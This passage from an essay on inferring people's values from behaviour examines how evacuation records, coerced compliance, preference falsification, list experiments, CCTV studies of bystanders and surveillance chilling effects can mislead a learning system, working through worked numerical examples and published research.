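### When people had reasons to stay

A learner that accounts for missing options could make the opposite mistake and treat everyone who stayed as trapped. In Riverside, 16 of the 136 households that stayed could have left. If the learner classes ten of these as trapped too, it estimates the gap as ln(64 / 6), or 2.37, instead of 1.39. If it classes all 16 as trapped, it ignores whatever reasons they had for staying, and the formula gives an infinitely strong preference for leaving because every household counted as able to leave did so.

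Some people do stay for reasons they endorse. Anthropology Now's *Standing in the Need* tells of two cousins, Buffy and Terb, who stayed in Louisiana when their family drove to Texas before Katrina. They could presumably have joined them. Terb worked at a hospital and helped move the sick to safety. Buffy supervised a local government road crew and thought staying was the only responsible choice, because he wanted to help residents who were elderly or disabled or had no transport. He found the experience terrifying. A learner that classed him as trapped would miss a value he had acted on at risk to himself.

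It is hard to say how many of the people who stayed through Katrina resembled Buffy. Governing's *Why They Stayed* reports a survey of people in shelters after the storm. In it, 55 percent said they had no car, but 56 percent said they could have found a way to leave, and 42 percent said they could not. If the same people answered both questions, at least 11 percent had no car but said they could have left. In another 2005 survey, Gallup asked 492 Red Cross applicants who had not left before the storm to explain why in their own words. Only 6 percent mentioned transport, while 40 percent said they had not expected the storm to be so bad.

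These surveys differ partly because they reached different people. Shelter residents were probably among those with the fewest resources, and only a quarter of Gallup's full sample had spent a night in a shelter. The questions differed too. Someone who had no car and expected a mild storm might give only the second reason when asked why she stayed, because she had never looked for a lift.

Gallup's respondents rarely described themselves as the outside observers had. Only 2 percent said they were stubborn or did not want to leave, and 5 percent said they stayed to protect property or animals. People may be reluctant to call themselves stubborn. But 7 percent said they were keeping the family together, and in the shelter survey 23 percent said they stayed to care for someone physically unable to leave.

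Even a poor household that stayed may have had an alternative. *Evacuation, extended displacement and recovery*, a study of 51 low-income women from New Orleans who had lived in public housing, found that most could overcome a lack of money by pooling resources with people they knew. Those who stayed had most often chosen to, based on how dangerous they thought the storm would be. The sample is small, and women with fewer friends or relatives to call on may have fared worse.

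Some people were trapped and also had reasons to stay. A woman with no car, for example, might have stayed with her elderly neighbors even if someone had offered her a seat. Her concern for them is real, and she may endorse it on reflection. But her staying isn't evidence of it, because without a way to leave she would have stayed whether or not she cared about them. The learner would have to look at a choice she did have, such as whether to give the neighbors her last clean water.

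Some of the reasons people give for staying may be adapted preferences of the kind Li describes. That is a reason to ask whether someone would still endorse staying if she had the means to leave, but not to dismiss what she says.

### What the record would have to include

To tell these cases apart, a learner would need to know each household's means, what warnings it received and who depended on it.

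Whether people can evacuate depends on more than owning a car. A five-seat car is too small for a family of seven, and someone without a car may have a neighbor with a spare seat. *Understanding vulnerability to flood-induced disasters*, a review of research on flood evacuations, notes that people who can't leave independently often depend on neighbors for transport, which causes uncertainty and delay. It also cites a US study in which people without vehicles had great difficulty reaching shelters, even in areas with plenty of shelters. The learner would therefore need to know who could get a ride, what it would cost them and whether they had anywhere to go.

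The useful facts about a warning are when it arrived, whether the household understood it and whether it explained how to leave. In the survey that Governing describes, a quarter of respondents had not heard the evacuation order, and 32 percent of those who had heard it said it did not clearly explain how to get out. *Evacuation and Transportation Barriers Among Vulnerable Populations in Natural Hazard-Related Disasters* finds that information about transport is often inconsistent or inaccessible to older, disabled and chronically ill people. A log of the alerts officials sent would not prove that any of these people knew about a bus.

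The number of dependents is not enough, because dependents can make people more or less likely to leave. *Pet Ownership and Evacuation Prior to Hurricane Irene* cites a study of floods in Yuba County, California, in which households with children were twice as likely to evacuate as those without, while households with more dogs or cats were more likely to stay. Parents presumably wanted to get their children to safety, and many could put them in the car. The learner would need to know whether each dependent could travel, whether the destination would accept them, and who would look after them if the rest of the household left.

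Some of this information is easy to collect. After the attack on the World Trade Center, researchers asked Lower Manhattan residents who had not left their homes to check every reason that applied. According to *The Association between Socioeconomic Status and Race/Ethnicity with Home Evacuation*, the choices included wanting to remain with the home, not having the money to leave and having no other place to go. A record of the residents' movements would not show these differences. Asking people afterwards has its own weaknesses, but even this short list separates a wish to stay from a lack of alternatives.

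Even a complete record would not show what the 120 trapped households in Riverside wanted. The corrected estimate of 1.39 comes entirely from their neighbors, and it applies to the trapped households only because everyone in the example has the same preference by assumption. In a real district, people without transport might be older, more religious or more attached to the street.

Giving these households the missing option would show what they prefer. Suppose the city sends buses to Riverside a day before the next hurricane, with room for wheelchairs and pets, and someone knocks on every door to explain where the buses are going. If about 96 of the 120 households get on, they share their neighbors' preference. If only 30 do, most of them had reasons to stay unrelated to transport, and the learner was wrong to assume they wanted what their neighbors wanted.

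## What a choice made under threat shows

Unlike the trapped households in Riverside, which had only one option, a person under threat usually has two, but one has become very dangerous. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle discusses a ship's captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. He says that nobody would throw goods away for its own sake, but any sensible man would do so to save himself and his crew. He calls such acts "mixed" and thinks they are closer to voluntary acts than to involuntary ones, because the captain could have kept the cargo and had good reason at that moment not to.

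In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) uses the same example to reach a simpler conclusion. "Fear and liberty are consistent," he writes, since the captain throws the goods overboard very willingly and may refuse if he likes. Hobbes says the same of a man who pays a debt only for fear of prison.

Both philosophers think the captain makes a choice. Hobbes asks only whether anything stopped him from doing otherwise, while Aristotle also considers what he would have wanted without the storm. A learner needs that information too. If its data show only that a man threw forty bales of wool into the sea, it may infer that he didn't want the wool. Adding the storm to the data lets it infer that he values his crew's lives and his own above the wool, a preference he would probably still endorse on a calm day.

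### Threats from people and pressure from circumstances

Aristotle puts the captain in the same class as a man who must do something shameful to stop a tyrant from killing his parents and children. Most philosophers would now say that the tyrant coerces the man but the storm does not coerce the captain.

The most influential account of the difference is Robert Nozick's, from 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarizes it, one person coerces another into not doing something when:

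- the first wants to stop the second from doing it;
- he tells her that if she does it, he will bring about a consequence that makes doing it worse for her than not doing it;
- she finds this credible;
- she does not do it, partly to make that consequence less likely.

A storm wants nothing and tells the captain nothing, so it can't coerce him.

Harry Frankfurt doubted that a person's freedom depends on whether a threat comes from someone else or from nature. A university handout, *Coercion* (2026), describes his example of a man at a fork in the road. In one version, someone on the hillside will start an avalanche if the man goes left. In the other, the man notices that going left will set one off naturally. Either way, the man's desire to live moves him irresistibly to go right, and Frankfurt saw no reason to call him freer in one case than in the other.

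An observer seems able to infer equally little whether a threat comes from nature or from a person. If a man takes one road to avoid an avalanche, his choice reveals little about which road he would otherwise have preferred, even if someone has threatened to start the avalanche. But a person who makes threats can raise the penalty until he gets the behavior he wants, whereas a storm doesn't get worse because a captain hesitates. When citizens comply with a determined government, we may therefore learn more about the government than about them.

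In a mandatory evacuation, it can be hard to tell a threat from a description of the circumstances. Suppose a county imposes a $500 fine on anyone who stays. That is a threat, because residents can normally stay at home without paying. Suppose instead that an official says no rescuers will come after 8 p.m. He is describing the circumstances if the wind will be too strong for rescue crews, but he is threatening the residents if the crews could come and he is keeping them back to make people leave. The residents hear the same sentence in both cases and have the same reason to go.

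After a disaster, a shopkeeper who charges $10 for water that cost $2 last week makes his customers worse off than they would normally be, which might look like a threat on Nozick's account. Frankfurt thinks a merchant who raises his prices is usually just making a poorer offer. In his view, the higher price is a threat only if the merchant has the buyer in his power, meaning that she badly needs the water, can't readily get it elsewhere and faces an unfair price. The owner of the only open shop in a flooded town might have that power.

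Disputes over whether a proposal is a threat or an offer are about which situation to compare it with. Nozick's hardest example is a slave owner who regularly beats a man and promises to spare him if he does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. A learner needs to know what the man expected to happen if he did the task and if he did not. Those expectations are the same whether we call the proposal a threat or an offer, so the learner doesn't have to settle which it is. Likewise, a $500 fine affects what people do whether or not the county was right to impose it.

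However, Nozick's account counts only successful threats as coercion, so anyone collecting data on "coerced acts" would miss everyone who refused.

### What compliance and refusal reveal

Let *D* be how much a person dislikes complying, compared with refusing, if we ignore the penalty. Let *K* be the expected penalty for refusing, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by how bad the punishment would be. If the person picks the better option, then:

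```
she complies:  D ≤ K
she refuses:   D > K
```

Suppose a government orders its clerks to attend a rally. One clerk thinks that if she stays away, there is a one-in-five chance that her manager will notice and she will lose her job. Losing it would be as bad for her as losing 50 units of reward, so the expected penalty for staying away is *K* = 0.2 × 50 = 10. If she goes, her dislike of going is at most 10. It could be 9, if she hates the government but the risk of losing her job slightly outweighs that, or −5, if she enjoys rallies and would have gone anyway.

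How much we can learn from an act depends on the size of the threat. In this example, before the rally, the clerks' values of *D* are spread evenly between −20 and 80, with an average of 30. The table shows what a learner could infer from each clerk's choice under a small or large expected penalty.

| Expected penalty | Clerks who attend | Average *D* of those who attend | Average *D* of those who refuse |
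|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | −5 | 45 |
| 70 | 90% | 25 | 75 |

Learning that a clerk attended lowers the estimate of her dislike from 30 to −5 if the penalty is small, but only to 25 if it is large, because nearly everyone attends under the large penalty. Learning that she refused raises the estimate to 45 if the penalty is small and to 75 if it is large. If the penalty were 80 or more, everyone would attend, and the learner could infer nothing from their attendance.

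Under the noisy-rational model, these limits are less strict, since people sometimes choose the worse option. But a learner that ignores the threat will still infer badly wrong values. If a clerk has *D* = 8 and faces *K* = 10, then at β = 1 she attends about 88 percent of the time. A learner whose model omits the penalty would infer that her *D* is −2 and that she likes rallies.

The bound also assumes that people act on their own ranking of the options, and extreme fear can prevent that. Frankfurt describes a man with a pathological terror of bees who will do whatever he is told to avoid a sting, even if he thinks it would be more reasonable to put up with the sting. He complies even though *D* is greater than *K* in his own judgment. Frankfurt reserves the word "coercion" for cases like this, in which a person cannot resist a motive he would rather not act on. The penalty bound works for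 what he calls duress, in which someone hands over his wallet because that seems the sensible thing to do.

Aristotle says that we pardon people who give way to pressure that nobody could withstand. But he also thinks there may be acts that a person should die rather than commit, and he finds it absurd that Alcmaeon, in a play by Euripides, claims he was forced to kill his mother. Someone who holds such a principle would refuse whatever the penalty, but a single refusal shows only that a person disliked the act more than the penalty she faced.

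### Hidden opposition

When people are threatened over what they say, many of them lie. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. In Mounk's interview *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, he defines it as misrepresenting one's preferences "under perceived social pressures." His examples include Jews in Spain five hundred years ago who pretended to be Christians because they feared the Inquisition.

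*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) turns the idea into a model of revolution. Each person chooses whether to support the government or the opposition in public. She weighs her reputation, which includes the rewards and punishments other people give her, against her integrity, which suffers when she says something she doesn't believe. In terms of the penalty bound, *K* is the reputational advantage of staying loyal to the government, and *D* is the loss of integrity from pretending. *K* shrinks as the opposition grows, because its supporters can reward and protect each other.

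Suppose ten shopkeepers hang the president's portrait in their windows, although all ten privately want him gone. The first and second would each take the portrait down if they saw one bare window. The third would need to see two, the fourth three, and so on up to the tenth, who would need to see nine. No window is bare, so all the portraits stay up. Then the police beat the first shopkeeper's son, and he takes his portrait down without waiting for anyone. The second sees one bare window and follows, the third sees two and does the same, and by evening all the portraits are down.

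An observer counting portraits would have found ten supporters in the morning and none at night, although nobody had changed sides in private. A small difference in one shopkeeper could also have changed the outcome. If the third shopkeeper had needed to see three bare windows instead of two, the protest would have stopped at two shops, and most of the street would still have displayed portraits, even though private opinions were nearly the same.

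This would explain why revolutions take well-informed people by surprise. In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled the country 16 months later. As late as the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates that he expected the Shah to survive it.

It is harder to show that the theory is right. A government can also fall quickly because people really change their minds, or because the ruling group splits. Kuran's model allows for both, and he told Mounk that nobody can know in advance which event will start the process. In Tunisia, dozens of people had set themselves on fire before the street vendor whose death began the Arab Spring. A theory that fits both the events that start revolutions and the similar events that don't is difficult to test against revolutions alone.

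The model also gives a learner reason to doubt that everyone celebrating afterwards is sincere. Once the opposition looks likely to win, people who privately prefer the old government also start to hide their preference. Kuran expects those who prefer it most strongly to hold out longest, since pretending is hardest for them, and he notes that some of the Shah's supporters stayed loyal at great risk even after his fall.

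In this model, one person's public stance has almost no effect on whether the government falls, so she decides by comparing what loyalty gains her with how much she minds lying. *D* therefore doesn't measure how much she wants the government gone. Kuran assumes that people with the same private preference mind lying equally. If that is false, a bitter opponent who lies easily could keep her portrait up longer than a mild critic who can't bear to lie.

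### Asking without exposing the answer

List experiments are designed to measure hidden opinions by letting people answer a sensitive question without revealing their own view. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) used the method to study support for Vladimir Putin. They randomly divided about 1,600 Russians into two groups. The first group saw the names of three politicians and said how many they supported, but not which ones. The second group did the same with Putin's name added to the list.

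In January 2015, the first group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second 1.92. Since the second group's list differed only by including Putin, the difference of 0.81 suggests that 81 percent supported him. When interviewers asked directly, 86 percent said they did. The five-point gap could be due to chance, so the experiment gave little sign that people were lying.

The protection isn't complete, because someone who answers "none" reveals that she doesn't support Putin, and someone who answers "four" reveals that she does. The method works best if most respondents support some but not all of the other people on the list.

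Frye and colleagues repeated the experiment between 2020 and 2022, as the Russian state became more repressive, and found much larger gaps. On its own, this would suggest that many more people had started to hide their opposition, but the researchers also ran versions of the experiment about figures whom Russians should feel free to like or dislike, such as Fidel Castro and the former Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

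| Figure and date | Asked directly | List experiment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86 | 81 | 5 |
| Castro, 2015 | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| Putin, June 2021 | 69 | 48 | 21 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61 | 39 | 22 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84 | 63 | 21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54 | 40 | 14 |

Artificial deflation, the tendency to count too few items as a list gets longer, is a better explanation than fear, since it is hard to believe that a fifth of Russians were afraid to admit that they didn't care for Brezhnev. If deflation lowered the list estimates for Putin and Castro equally in June 2022, it would account for 14 points of Putin's 21-point gap, leaving 7 for preference falsification. When Frye and colleagues replaced the other politicians on the lists with statements, such as one about reading more than one newspaper a week, the gap was 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro, which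 by the same reasoning leaves nothing for preference falsification.

They cautiously conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested. The results for Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader whom Russia had arrested in January 2021, partly support this. In February 2021, 20 percent of people said directly that they supported him, and the estimate from one list was 21 percent. If fear explained the gaps for other figures, Russians would have to have been afraid to answer honestly about Castro and Brezhnev but not about Navalny, which seems unlikely. But if deflation lowered Navalny's list figure too, his real support was higher than people admitted. The list estimates are also uncertain by roughly ten points either way, so the method could easily miss a modest amount of lying.

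Two online surveys in China in June and November 2020, each of about 2,000 people, found larger gaps between direct answers and list experiments. In June, 94 percent said directly that they supported Xi Jinping, while the list experiments put his support at 65 to 70 percent. Agreement that China's system of government is best was 86 percent when people were asked directly and just over 50 percent in the list experiments. Only 8 percent of those who said they wouldn't protest gave fear as their reason when asked directly, but the lists suggested that nearly 40 percent of all respondents avoided protests out of fear.

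Deflation could explain part of the first two results, but not the third, because deflation makes estimates too low and the third estimate went up. Careless answers could also have contributed, since picking numbers at random moves the list estimate toward 50 percent, which would lower Xi's figure and raise the one for fear. But about 60 percent of people would have had to answer at random to bring 94 percent down to 67, and almost all of them to bring 86 percent down to 51. The results also barely changed when the researchers left out inattentive respondents. So preference falsification was probably substantial, although its size is uncertain. Some people may have hidden their opposition even in the list experiments, for fear that someone was monitoring their answers online.

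Even a perfect list experiment would show a learner only what share of a group holds an opinion, not who holds it, how strongly they hold it, or whether they would keep it on reflection.

### Could a learner correct for the threat?

A learner that knows the penalty, *K*, can easily correct for it. The clerk attends 88 percent of rallies, which implies that *K* exceeds her dislike, *D*, by about 2. If *K* is 10, her *D* is about 8. But any error in the learner's value for *K* causes an equal error in its estimate of *D*. A learner that thought the penalty was 3 would put her dislike at about 1.

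The relevant penalty is the one she expected, which may not appear in official records, since her manager could have been bluffing. A threat can also be so effective that nobody refuses and nobody goes to prison. A learner that estimated the danger from the number of arrests would then set *K* to zero and mistake everyone's obedience for enthusiasm. The penalty also varies between people. A clerk with an uncle in the ministry risks less than one without, so we learn less from her absence.

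Comparing attendance under different penalties is more informative than looking at attendance under one. If 30 percent of clerks attend when the expected penalty for staying away (*K*) is 10, and 50 percent attend when it is 30, then about 20 percent have a reluctance to attend (*D*) between 10 and 30. This inference works only if nothing else changes, and governments tend to raise penalties when opposition is already growing. A harsher penalty may also make people angrier, which would raise *D* along with *K*.

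Without such changes, a record of obedience gives only an upper limit on how much people disliked obeying. That limit can still be useful when the threat is small. A man who reports his neighbor to the police to avoid a $20 fine can't have minded very much, but if he does it to save his children, we learn almost nothing about how he feels toward the neighbor.

The people who refused give much better evidence, as long as they knew about the threat, believed it and could have complied. A clerk who missed the rally because her bus broke down did not refuse. The reason for a refusal may also be unclear. A clerk might stay away because she despises the president or because her son is ill. Some people also defy a government partly to impress friends who oppose it, so the reputational pressure Kuran describes can encourage defiance too.

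The learner also can't infer everyone else's values from those of the refusers. Suppose that *K* is 75 for all 1,000 clerks in a ministry and 50 of them stay at home. The learner can conclude that about 5 percent dislike the rally by more than 75. It can't tell whether the other 950 are devoted to the president or mostly loathe him and attend because they have children to feed.

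## Surveillance: what is recorded and how being watched changes conduct

Video seems to avoid some of the problems with police logs and news reports because it records what people do without labeling it looting or panic. But even accurately described footage can mislead a learner through selection bias and reactivity. Selection bias is error that occurs because some people or events are more likely than others to appear in a record. Reactivity is a change in behavior caused by knowing or suspecting that someone is watching.

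Suppose a camera outside a bar films a man pulling two fighters apart. If operators save only the most dramatic footage, he may be unlike most people who see a fight. He may also have stepped in partly because he noticed the camera. Putting cameras on every street would help with the selection bias, but it could also lead more people to change their behavior because they know they are being filmed.

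### Which conflicts end up on record

Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I be Helped?*, used street cameras to find out how often bystanders step in when people argue or fight in public. They started with 1,225 clips from Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, a small city in England. Camera operators working for the cities had instructions to record every conflict they saw, from animated disagreements to serious violence. The researchers kept a clip only if it met all of these conditions:

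- It came from an inner-city area.
- It showed a conflict between at least two people, rather than a traffic accident, a robbery or a drug deal.
- No police or paramedics were there when the conflict began.
- It did not duplicate another clip.
- The picture was clear enough to show what people did, with almost no breaks.

Philpot and colleagues' final sample had 219 conflicts, 95 from the UK, 63 from the Netherlands and 61 from South Africa. They counted everyone present as a bystander except the two people who started the conflict. Intervening meant making a calming gesture or touch, blocking the fighters, pulling an aggressor away, consoling a victim or helping someone who was hurt. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 percent of the conflicts. The rate did not differ clearly between the three countries, although people feel much less safe in central Cape Town.

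Earlier studies that Philpot and colleagues cite had found much lower rates:

| Record | What counted | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Official files on reported assaults (1983) | Attempts to mediate | 10.8% |
| Police files on public assaults (2017) | Any bystander intervening | 73.8% |
| Observers in bars (1999 and 2013) | Attempts to calm the conflict | 26.2–39.5% |
| Street cameras (2019) | Calming, blocking, separating, consoling or practical help | 90.9% |

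The studies in this table counted different acts, so the table doesn't show that people became more helpful. An open-handed gesture that counts as help on video might not count as mediation in a file. Philpot and colleagues considered whether their definition was too generous, and in a random sample of 85 clips they found only one where the only help was consoling someone. Their count was also strict in some ways. The videos had no sound, so the researchers missed anyone who shouted "calm down," and they did not count people who used aggression to end a fight.

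Recording methods also differ in what they miss. A police file contains what witnesses remembered and what an officer thought worth writing down. An observer in a crowded bar can watch only part of the room. A woman who steps between two men for four seconds could be missing from both records, whereas researchers can replay a video until they are sure what happened.

Police files also leave out conflicts the police never heard about. Liebst, Philpot and colleagues point out in *The Helpful Bystander* that this can happen because a bystander settled the conflict first. For example, if bystanders helped in 900 of 1,000 conflicts, and the police heard about 20 percent of those 900 and 60 percent of the other 100, they would open 180 files that mention help and 60 that do not. Help would then appear in 75 percent of the files, although it happened in 90 percent of the conflicts.

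Selection of this kind could explain the whole gap between 73.8 and 90.9 percent, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the 10.8 percent. If bystanders helped in 90.9 percent of conflicts, selection alone could produce the 10.8 percent only if the police were about 80 times more likely to hear of a conflict when nobody helped than when someone did. Narrow definitions and incomplete files probably account for most of the gap between 10.8 and 90.9 percent.

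Philpot and colleagues' sample is selective too. The operators started recording when they noticed signs of aggression, so they may have missed quarrels that a friend quickly ended. The cameras covered central streets with many bars and restaurants, where some bystanders had probably been drinking. They covered none of the poorer townships around Cape Town, where crime is higher. The 90.9 percent figure is good evidence about what happens outside bars at night, but a learner should not assume it also holds in a flood.

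### Nine in ten conflicts, one in four bystanders

In the same 219 clips, somebody helped in nine out of ten conflicts, but most bystanders did not intervene. An average of 16.29 bystanders saw each conflict, and an average of 3.76, or roughly 23 percent, intervened. The clips therefore support two very different descriptions of people, depending on whether one counts conflicts or bystanders.

These figures are consistent. If each bystander had a 14 percent chance of stepping in, regardless of what the others did, a group of 16 would include at least one helper about 91 percent of the time.

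A learner's conclusion therefore depends on whether it treats the crowd or the person as the one choosing. Using the noisy-rational model with β = 1 and two options, it would get:

```
each crowd chooses:    ln(0.909 / 0.091)  =  2.3
each person chooses:   ln(0.23 / 0.77)    = −1.2
```

The first estimate implies a strong preference for helping, and the second implies a preference for standing by. The first is unsuitable for measuring an individual's values because a crowd counts as helping if even one member helps. The second is also flawed because it assumes that all 16 people had a useful way to help.

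Psychologists have mostly studied the individual. In 1964, newspapers reported that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York for half an hour without helping. Later research has questioned that account, but the reports led the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané to run experiments on why people fail to act. They found that a person is less likely to help when others are present, which is now called the bystander effect. They proposed that responsibility spreads across everyone there, so each person feels less of it.

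A victim can be more likely to get help in a crowd even if the bystander effect makes each person less likely to act. If two people are present and each has a 50 percent chance of helping, the victim gets help 75 percent of the time. With ten people who each have a 20 percent chance, that rises to 89 percent. Philpot and colleagues found that each additional bystander raised the odds of at least one person intervening by about 10 percent. They did not test whether each individual became less likely to act.

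In the laboratory, the bystander effect seems to depend on danger. In an experiment described in *The Psychologist*, participants watched a man become aggressive toward a woman, either alone or beside an actor who shrugged and said they didn't want to get involved. When the aggressor was small, 50 percent of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6 percent of those beside the actor. When he was large and strong, the figures were 44 and 40 percent. A meta-analysis by Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), *The bystander-effect*, also found that the effect weakens or even reverses in dangerous situations, and *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* (2025) treats this as established.

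Footage of real violence complicates that conclusion. In *Social relations and presence of others predict bystander intervention*, Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2019) studied 764 bystanders in 81 violent incidents filmed in Copenhagen. They expected each person to be more likely to step in when the crowd was larger, but found the opposite.

*Social relations and presence of others affect bystander intervention*, a preprint of the study, offers an explanation other than apathy for why some bystanders did not step in. Earlier camera research suggests that about three people are enough to calm a typical fight. An average of 18 bystanders were present in Copenhagen, so most of them may have seen that others already had the situation under control. If so, a man who stood back after three people had separated the fighters had little left to do. A learner that counts him as unwilling to help makes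 the same mistake as one that counts a family without a car as unwilling to leave. To avoid this mistake, the learner would need to know what each person could see when he might have acted.

The footage is also weaker evidence of concern for strangers than the figure of 90.9 percent might suggest. In Copenhagen, the odds of intervening were about 20 times higher for people who seemed to know someone in the conflict. The true difference may be smaller, because the coders judged who knew whom partly from people's behavior and may have assumed that someone who stepped in was a friend, though they checked unclear cases against police files. Philpot and colleagues counted friends as bystanders too, so many of their helpers could have been looking after someone they had come out with.

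### What people read after learning about surveillance

None of these studies shows whether the bystanders were thinking about the cameras. To measure how being watched changes behavior, researchers need to compare people who believe someone may be watching with people who don't, or the same people before and after they learn that someone may be watching.

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether the news had a chilling effect, which occurs when people avoid a lawful activity because they fear the attention or consequences it might bring. He counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism-related terms on a government watch list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack." The articles received about 81 million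 views from January 2012 to August 2014.

Average monthly views after the revelations were about 19 percent lower than before. To account for any existing trend, Penney also fitted one line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, and found an immediate drop of more than 30 percent between them. But the article on Hamas had far more readers than usual during two wars in Gaza, and without it the drop was just under 25 percent. Views of Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15 percent at the same time, so a chilling effect could account for roughly 10 points of the drop. An earlier study of Google searches for sensitive terms had found a fall of about 5 percent.

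Penney compared the 30 most sensitive articles with articles that should not worry anyone. In one analysis, readership fell by 26 percent for the sensitive articles and by 19 percent for articles about domestic security agencies. When he corrected for the similarity between neighboring months, the figures were 25 and 7 percent. Readership of articles about infrastructure, such as bridges, fell by only 2 percent. The sensitive articles lost a larger share of their readers than the others, but the size of the difference depends a good deal on the method.

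The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises Penney's care, but notes that his data cover only visits from desktop computers, which people were gradually replacing with phones. This shift could help explain a slow decline, but probably not a sudden drop within a month.

A more serious challenge came after Penney submitted a version of his analysis in a lawsuit by Wikipedia's parent organization against the NSA. The US government's statistician replied in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) that views had peaked in April and were already falling in May, before the surveillance became public. Salzberg suggests the Boston Marathon bombing that April as one possible reason for the peak. If he is right, some of the June decline that looks like fear of surveillance came from readers losing interest in the bombing.

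Salzberg also objects that Penney's method assumes the trend changed only once, in June 2013. He adds that combining the 48 articles hides large differences between them, and that data up to 2018 show no lasting decline. Penney replied that looking at the articles one by one mainly adds noise, but in a test Salzberg ran, the differences between them were systematic.

The evidence seems to support a modest drop in reading, probably smaller than 25 percent, but does not establish that the drop was permanent. *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (Tucker, 2021) concludes more confidently that research since the revelations shows a meaningful chilling effect on searches, Wikipedia use and other online behavior. However, Penney's 415 survey respondents rated their likelihood of avoiding these topics under government monitoring at 2.62 on average, slightly below the midpoint of a scale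 from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

Even a small average effect can matter if it falls mostly on certain people. Karpa's *Surveillance Silences the Informed* describes an experiment in Kazakhstan in which surveillance raised self-censorship by 0.9 percentage points among people who did not follow international media, a rise that could easily be chance. The effect was 5.3 points larger among people who did. A learner that relied on what Kazakhs said under surveillance would miss some of the views of the best-informed people and, as with the clerks at the rally, could mistake their caution for agreement.

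### Pictures of eyes

Some researchers have claimed that even a picture of eyes makes people behave better when nobody is watching. If this "watching eyes" effect were large, almost any sign of surveillance could distort a record of behavior.

Many of the experiments use the dictator game, in which one person receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger. Nettle and colleagues (2013) combined seven such studies with 887 participants. Pictures of eyes raised the odds of giving something by 39 percent. If 60 percent of people would give without the eyes, about 68 percent would give with them. The pictures did not reliably increase the average gift.

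Larger analyses cast doubt on this. *The Psychologist* reports that Stefanie Northover and her colleagues pooled 26 experiments on the average amount people gave and 27 on whether they gave anything at all, the latter with nearly 20,000 participants. Neither analysis found a reliable effect, with effect sizes of 0.03 and 0.13 respectively. Evidence that the effect extends to moral opinions is also weak. *Effect of artificial surveillance cues on reported moral judgment* describes four experiments in which eyes made no detectable difference, and two small meta-analyses with mixed results.

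The evidence on antisocial behavior is more favorable to a watching-eyes effect. *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?* pools 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and finds that pictures of eyes reduced antisocial behavior by 35 percent, a large effect for such a simple intervention. But the experiments averaged only about 136 participants, and if researchers were less likely to publish experiments that found no effect, the true effect would be smaller.

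Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, argues that failed laboratory experiments do not refute the results from everyday settings. He suggests that the effect may be fragile in economic games but real and useful elsewhere, and that only replications under the right conditions could settle the matter. This defense of the field results is reasonable, but it implies that the effect depends heavily on the setting. A learner therefore can't correct for the effect by subtracting a standard amount of good behavior whenever a poster of eyes is present.

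These experiments are also a poor guide to real surveillance, because a picture of eyes cannot recognize anyone or call the police. People might ignore printed eyes and still behave differently in front of a neighbor with a phone.

### Does watched behavior show which norms people accept?

One could object that observation does not distort behavior at all. If people share water when others can see them, they at least know that sharing is considered right, and perhaps they agree. On this view, watched behavior shows which norms people accept, and unwatched behavior shows how often they fail to follow them.

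A man with a bad temper may shout at his children when he is alone with them and speak gently when a neighbor is in the room. If asked on a calm day, he would probably say he wants to be the man the neighbor sees. In his case, the watched behavior is closer to his considered values than the private behavior is.

But people can follow a norm without accepting it. A student who stops reading about dirty bombs because the NSA might notice may still see nothing wrong with reading about them, and may think the surveillance outrageous. In his 2025 book *Chilling Effects*, Penney explains chilling effects as a form of conformity, and people often conform to rules they dislike.

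Conformity can also hide differences between people. Nettle and colleagues suggest that images of eyes may make gifts more alike rather than more generous. If three people who would privately give $0, $5 and $10 each give $5 when watched, the average stays the same. An observer would learn what people consider a normal gift, but would wrongly conclude that all three are equally generous.

Fathi, Bateson and Nettle (2014), in *Effects of Watching Eyes and Norm Cues on Charitable Giving*, ask whether watching eyes make people care more about others or only make them conform more to what others do. These effects would differ where most people give very little. Greater concern for others should raise gifts there, but greater conformity might lead generous people to give less.

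How people behave when watched is fairly good evidence of what they believe others expect. To learn whether they accept a norm themselves, an observer would need to know whether they also follow it when they think nobody can see them, or criticize others for breaking it even when speaking up hurts them. Even then, someone who breaks a norm in private may still endorse it, as a man with a bad temper may believe he should stay calm.

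### Phones and posts in a disaster

Street cameras may stop working in a flood, so a learner might turn to phone locations and social media. Selection bias in phone data starts with who owns a phone. If the elderly father in the hurricane example doesn't have one, his household's record would show his daughter's movements but not his. A household of four adults with four phones would count as four decisions to leave, even if one person decided for everyone.

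The storm can then affect which phones keep reporting. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 phone owners leave a town and 400 stay. After the power fails, a company can still locate 90 percent of the phones that left but only 45 percent of those that stayed. That gives it 540 leavers and 180 stayers. If it drops the silent phones, it will report that 75 percent of people left, when the true figure is 60 percent. At β = 1, a learner would estimate the preference for leaving at 1.1 instead of 0.4.

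If the company instead assumed that a silent phone had not moved, it would count the 60 leavers whose phones went silent as stayers and report that 54 percent left. The same phone data can make people look more or less eager to leave than they were, depending on an assumption that the learner may never hear about. The woman whose phone "never moved" might also have left home without it.

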